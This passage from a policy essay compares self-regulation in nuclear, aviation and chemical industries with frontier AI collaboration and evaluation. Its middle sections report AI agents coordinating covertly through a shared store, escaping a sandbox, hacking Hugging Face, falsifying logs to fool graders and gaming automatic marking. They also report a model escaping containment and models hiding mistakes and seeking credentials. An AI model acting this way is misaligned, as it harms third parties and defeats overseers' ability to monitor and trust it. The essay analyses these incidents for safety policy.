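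AI has parts of such a system, in the Frontier Model Forum and the CERT Coordination Center, but no equivalent of NASA. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, accidentally gave an early version of Heron internet access and stopped it in time. She would have nowhere neutral to report the mistake that could both protect her from punishment and warn other companies.

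### Nuclear power and the regulator in the closet

The nuclear industry learned a similar lesson in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but no effective warning had reached Three Mile Island.

Later that year the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff borrowed from other plants, visit each plant about every two years. They spend a week or two watching people work, then grade the plant and discuss its weaknesses with the company's chief executive. The grades are confidential, but at an annual meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare, which embarrasses those with the lowest grades.

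Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their jointly owned insurer takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other large reactors have to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how well the others run their plants.

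The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up this system, with its own inspectors at every plant and the power to order a shutdown. Joseph Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the main study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered it to close.

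Rees also describes a case where peer pressure was not enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company's leaders had to listen.

Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He may well be right, but INPO's effect is hard to isolate because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO, which leaves no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this lack of a comparison group is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all companies join a programme at about the same time. Researchers who try to measure the effect of the Joint Commitment will have the same problem, because so few frontier developers are outside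 it.

Competition is another reason to be careful about copying INPO. King and Lenox observe that regulation limited competition between nuclear companies. A utility therefore lost few customers by teaching a neighbour to run its reactor better. AI developers compete directly, and some of what they know about making a model safe also makes it more useful, so sharing that knowledge could help a competitor.

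### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

The closest study of this question is Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel studied industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that committed to police themselves later improved.

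Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the commitments under an explicit threat of punishment, or if they had a poor record of obeying the law. A reasonable explanation for the different findings on inspection and threats is that regular inspection gives a company a lasting reason to behave well, while a company that promises reform to escape a penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed.

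The finding on poor records is a problem for anyone who hopes to use pledges to improve the worst developers, because those companies' promises are the least reliable.

### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

Andrew King, who co-wrote the first study of Responsible Care, later concluded that effective programmes have clear, impartial checks and use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). The three industries and Short and Toffel's study broadly support this view. They also suggest that, for a programme to work, the harm has to be measurable and companies have to lose something when another company fails.

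| Condition | Chemicals | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Accidents and reported emissions | Crashes and near misses | Unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures | Partly |
| Shared losses | Reputation | Public trust in flying | Reputation, insurance and liability | Weakly |
| Inspection | Self-scoring, then peer review, then certification | FAA inspectors and shared flight data | INPO teams and resident NRC inspectors | Partly, and mostly by invitation |
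| Credible regulator | Stronger on accidents than on many pollutants | FAA | NRC | In the EU on paper, not in the US |

**Measurable harm.** Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones. The nuclear industry had a similar problem because meltdowns are very rare, so it counted the smaller failures that might lead to one. AI companies could do the same. After its July incident, AISI published the share of test runs with unauthorised actions. That figure would be useful if every developer reported it on the same basis, but they don't. Outsiders can't calculate the rate themselves because they rarely know how often a model ran without trouble. Measurement is most advanced for hacking, while there is no agreement yet on which small failures are worth counting for loss of control.

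A disaster at one AI company would probably bring stricter rules for all of them, so they have a common interest in avoiding one. But a company can also benefit commercially when a rival fails. AI has no equivalent of the nuclear liability pool, though something like it is possible in principle. If Larkfield had to help pay for damage caused by other developers' models, it would want to know how carefully they tested them.

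A shared reputation can also lead companies to improve their industry's image instead of its safety. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after a major crisis in the chemical industry, an accident at one company did more harm to the others, and that this harm shrank once the industry had created its self-regulatory programme. The programme seems to have protected members from the effects of each other's accidents without measurably reducing pollution. King and Lenox warn that a trade association can serve its members by changing how the public sees a problem without fixing it. The AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum face the same temptation.

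AI developers still largely decide what outside testers see, whereas an airline can't choose which flights the FAA inspects. The audits due under the Joint Commitment could narrow this gap. But if auditors confirm only that a company has controls and a team to run them, the studies of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, give little reason to expect safer models. Auditors would also need to attack the controls and report how often the attacks succeeded.

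**A credible regulator.** The European Commission has strong powers but hasn't yet shown that it will use them. In the United States, neither CAISI nor the states can stop a release, though the federal government has informal power, as it showed in June when it cut off access to Claude Fable 5. That threat is less predictable than the one the NRC poses to nuclear operators, who know the rules, expect the inspectors and can usually tell what would get a plant closed. A developer that doesn't know what will provoke the government has good reason to stay friendly with officials, but less reason to invest in any particular safeguard.

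## Has collaboration made AI systems safer?

Collaboration has probably made some AI systems safer in a few respects, but nobody has measured by how much. Outside testers have found faults that companies then fixed, and the best-protected models are now much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. There is almost no evidence on whether actual harm has fallen. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were at a stage of development that outside testers were not examining.

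### Five steps from a promise to less harm

Before collaboration can reduce harm, several things usually have to happen in order:

1. A company makes a promise, for example to let outsiders test its models.
2. The promised activity takes place.
3. The activity turns up a fault.
4. Somebody fixes the fault.
5. Actual harm, or some measure of risk, falls.

Each step can happen without the next. Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, could promise a test and never run it, or allow only three days for it and find nothing. It could block the six-question trick that worked on Heron but not a seven-question version. Even a complete repair does little for the public if no attacker would have found the fault.

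| Step | Best evidence from AI | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Four sets of commitments since 2023, and published safety frameworks | Strong, because the texts are public |
| Activity | Tests by AISI, CAISI, METR and others, and company documents covering about half of the White House promises | Good, though much of it comes from the companies |
| Fault found | Ways round the safeguards of every system AISI has tested | Strong |
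| Fault fixed | OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic's rebuilt filters | Fair, but mostly from the companies' own accounts |
| Harm or risk falls | Two models, of which the newer took AISI far longer to break | Weak |

Most of the evidence cited for collaboration belongs in the first four rows. The ChatGPT Agent repair closed a route into users' accounts, so the risk presumably fell. But OpenAI published no measure of how hard the product was to attack before and after the repair, and outsiders can't tell whether a criminal would have found the same route.

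### Safeguards that take longer to break

The best evidence on the fifth step comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's specialists tested two leading systems, released six months apart, and needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in the first and more than seven hours in the second. The British government called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

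That figure partly reflects the difference between finding a published attack and developing a new one. For the first system, the specialist found and used a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time it originally took to discover. For the second, AISI had to develop a new attack. The gap in times still matters because real attackers can also use published weaknesses. But if someone published the second attack and the company failed to block it, breaking that system could take minutes instead of seven hours.

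Progress has also been uneven. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI often found it much easier to get answers to other kinds of harmful requests. Basic, widely available tricks still bypassed the safeguards of some recent systems. Open-weight models were particularly hard to protect.

In data from a public attack competition, more capable models did not resist attacks much better. General ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money its developer puts into them. This is encouraging because it means companies can choose to improve them.

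Stronger safeguards don't necessarily mean less risk, however, because the models have also become more capable. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. If a jailbreak became half as likely to work but its answer became three times as useful to an attacker, the expected danger would rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

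AISI argues more modestly that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare. It cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so a filter on a closed model might hold back a given ability for less than a year.

### How much credit do outside testers deserve?

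AISI links the improvement to companies training models to reason about safety rules, adding filters that monitor conversations as they happen, and putting more work into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. Outside testers helped most directly with finding and fixing jailbreaks, and sometimes with designing the filters. But the companies also had their own red teams, paid bounties to the public and had commercial reasons to avoid a scandal.

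How much outside testers added depends on what would have happened without them. AISI deserves most of the credit for finding a fault that OpenAI's staff would never have found, but if they would have found it a week later, AISI saved only a week. The weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent are a fairly good case for outside testing, because OpenAI had already released the product without finding them. For most of the dozen or so other reports that AISI sent OpenAI, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI would have found the faults itself.

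The selection problem in the White House scores and the Responsible Care studies applies here too, because the companies that worked with AISI for months were probably already among those investing most in safeguards.

AISI is judging work it took part in, and as a government institute it has an interest in showing that its partnerships succeed. But it reported that it broke every system, which makes the results more credible. Its attackers may also have become more skilled between the two tests, so the seven hours may understate the improvement.

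Companies can produce evidence of this kind without outside help. OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases in which a model had misbehaved inside the company, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be of low severity. Replaying the same cases is sensible because it keeps the situations constant, but OpenAI both chose the cases and graded the misses. In one miss, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing sessions, which an outside grader might have rated as more serious.

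### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers could already use, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent receives a piece of software and has to exploit a particular flaw in it. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and switched off the filters that block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

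Many of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the software through the specified flaw. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other while looking for ways to cheat. The harder the task and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join in.

The breach had a long build-up, which OpenAI set out in a technical report on 26 August:

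| 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for each other in a shared store of software, and used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Used the store so heavily that it failed | OpenAI found the break-in, rebuilt the store and resumed its hacking tests |
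| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
| 16 July | Were still running in OpenAI's tests | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, connect them to the breach and disclose it |

The agents obtained some of Hugging Face's internal data and four private collections of its code. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

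Hugging Face was therefore the first to tell the public that something had happened, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents might be responsible. The two companies then quickly worked out the connection. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. This collaboration between a developer and the company its agents had harmed was useful, but it happened after the damage was done.

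OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The alert of 27 June is the hardest to excuse because staff correctly traced it to agents that were using the store to pass messages and move around the network, but the test continued. A week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the messages were. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

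As Apollo Research argued, tests of finished models could not have caught this. An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have argued for stopping the test on 27 June. But OpenAI's own staff had the relevant information and decided to continue, so an evaluator without the power to stop the test might have changed nothing.

### What METR could and couldn't investigate

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

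In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group.

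The investigation had narrow terms. OpenAI set the dates it covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models were involved, what they did and how they reasoned. According to the version published by Redwood Research, the investigators were not to assess:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
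- how the behaviour arose in training;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked;
- whether its planned repairs would be effective.

In terms of the five steps, the outsiders could help to describe the fault but not judge the fix.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. This affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

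OpenAI was generous in other respects. It had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the investigators back when they pointed out gaps in the data. The number of agent records they could study rose from about 285 to about 1,300. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators could not read all the material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied. The investigators had no access to the main research model, so they couldn't test how it would behave in other situations.

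Despite these limits, the outsiders reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it. If they are right, hiding the answers more carefully would not remove the reason for the attack.

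The two accounts also seem to differ on whether the agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The investigators found at least 96 records, about 7% of those they had, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All of these were small tests. The companies' graders and the investigators may have been looking at different logs, but the discrepancy is worth resolving because monitoring depends on accurate records.

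According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a fuller inquiry could take weeks or months and would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's remedies dealt with the causes. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. That seems a reasonable aim for the worst incidents, because OpenAI volunteered for this investigation and a company with more to hide could decline.

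### What changed after the breach

OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, promised "strict controls" while it patched the flaws, according to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It agreed the terms of the outside investigation on 29 July, so at least this first response was not a result of the investigation.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun monitoring its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions more closely. OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but staff had received an alert in June and let the test continue. A new rule addresses that failure more directly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish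 within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its repair plan, another research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI had not finished all the planned work, so the escape doesn't prove that the plan was wrong, but it shows why a list of repairs is weak evidence that risk has fallen.

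OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing this kind of training. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star", so for now they are more a goal than a finished practice.

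OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes a new offline training environment. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the environment, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines (software that isolates one program from the rest of a computer) and new paths to the internet. It is much better for OpenAI to find these faults itself than for another company to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

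People disagree about whether measures like these will be enough. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many of the recent incidents. The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. The events of June support the security experts, since agents in many separate tests shared the same login to the software store. The September escape partly supports the researchers. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress were both to blame.

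The breach has probably done more than any earlier pledge to change how OpenAI trains its models. It also affected the company's policy. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company's investigations show why the whole industry needs stronger standards, and asks governments to require developers to secure their systems. Outside investigators helped OpenAI understand the breach, but the damage to another company made the problem impossible to ignore.

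### Why counting incidents can't settle the question

It would be simpler to count AI incidents each year and see whether the number falls as collaboration grows. But changes in reporting distort such counts, as they do in the incident databases, and so does growing use:

reported incidents = U × r × d

The number of reported AI incidents equals the amount people use AI systems, multiplied by the rate of incidents per use and the share of incidents that anyone detects and reports. Suppose, for illustration, that over two years use triples, the incident rate halves and the share reported doubles. The count would triple (3 × ½ × 2 = 3), even though each use had become half as risky. All three quantities are certainly changing, and outsiders don't have good estimates of any of them.

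On 16 September, for example, OpenAI announced six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In some, models hid mistakes or invented data, and in others they looked for login credentials they had no permission to use. A graph based on the date of disclosure would count all six in September and show a sudden surge.

Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI now plans to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases will take longer. Chen pointed out that the industry has no common standard for what to disclose. A company that publishes nothing will therefore look safer than OpenAI, whether or not it is safer.

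It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one breach or as 700 agents misbehaving. AISI's own incident that July could count as one event, 10 test runs or 19 unauthorised actions. By choosing the definition, an analyst could probably show either a rising or a falling trend.

Dividing by the number of test runs would help, but the models and tests change too. Agents in ExploitGym were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them work for longer. If next year's tests allow agents twice as much time, the rate could rise even if the models behave better under the same conditions. Comparing companies brings back the selection problem. A company that cooperates may be more careful than others, but it may also have more powerful models and be more willing to admit what those models did.

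### A study that could tell us more

A better study would use a lottery to decide which models get outside testing first. This design is fairly simple, but no published study of frontier models appears to have used it yet.

Suppose several developers enter 24 forthcoming models in a trial. Each model gets its developer's normal internal testing. A lottery picks 12 models for outside evaluators to test first, with deep access, for eight weeks. The other 12 then get the same outside testing. This design is called staggered access. Because chance decides the order, the two groups should be similar in other respects, including how much their developers care about safety.

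The researchers would need to choose one main measure in advance. A good candidate is the number of hours a separate red team needs to find a universal jailbreak, using a fixed list of forbidden requests. The team would measure this at the start and again after eight weeks, without knowing which models had received early testing. The results might look like this, with all the figures invented:

| Average hours to find a jailbreak (invented) | At the start | After eight weeks | Change |
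|---|---|---|---|
| Early outside testing | 5 | 15 | +10 |
| Outside testing not yet started | 5 | 10 | +5 |

Outside testing added five of the 10 hours. The comparison with the second group shows that the other five would have come anyway, from the developers' own work.

Twenty-four models may still be too few. If the changes typically varied by about six hours from one model to another, the margin of error would be about five hours either way, so the true benefit could be anything from almost nothing to about 10 hours. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many models, and there may not be 96 suitable ones.

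One solution is to run the lottery within each model. Evaluators could test a random half of the forbidden-request categories, such as fraud or hacking, and the red team could then compare the two halves. This would produce many more comparisons from the same models. But it would underestimate the benefit if a repair in one category strengthened the others, as a redesigned filter might.

A different lottery could test whether it matters who chooses the evaluator. A neutral body could plant a set of known, harmless faults in test copies of each model, then send some models to evaluators picked by the developer and others to evaluators drawn at random. If the developer-picked evaluators reported an average of 8 of 20 planted faults and the randomly drawn ones reported 13 (these figures are also invented), that would be a good reason to stop letting developers choose. The Gujarat experiment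 with pollution auditors suggests that a difference is likely, but it changed several things at once.

The most serious objection is that delaying Heron's testing for the sake of an experiment would be unethical if Heron might help someone make a weapon. The lottery should therefore leave out any model above its developer's danger threshold, and developers should not release the others until outside testing is complete. The red team would normally keep its first findings to itself until the second measurement, because reporting them would help the untested group, but it would need a clear rule for reporting urgent faults sooner.

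Developers would also have to accept a delay and the risk of an embarrassing result. Few are likely to volunteer for that alone, so a government or a large customer might have to make participation a condition of doing business. The audits under the Joint Commitment could have provided a small trial, but all six companies have the same deadline for engaging an auditor, so there is no later group to compare them with. The companies could still draw lots to set the order in which the audits begin.
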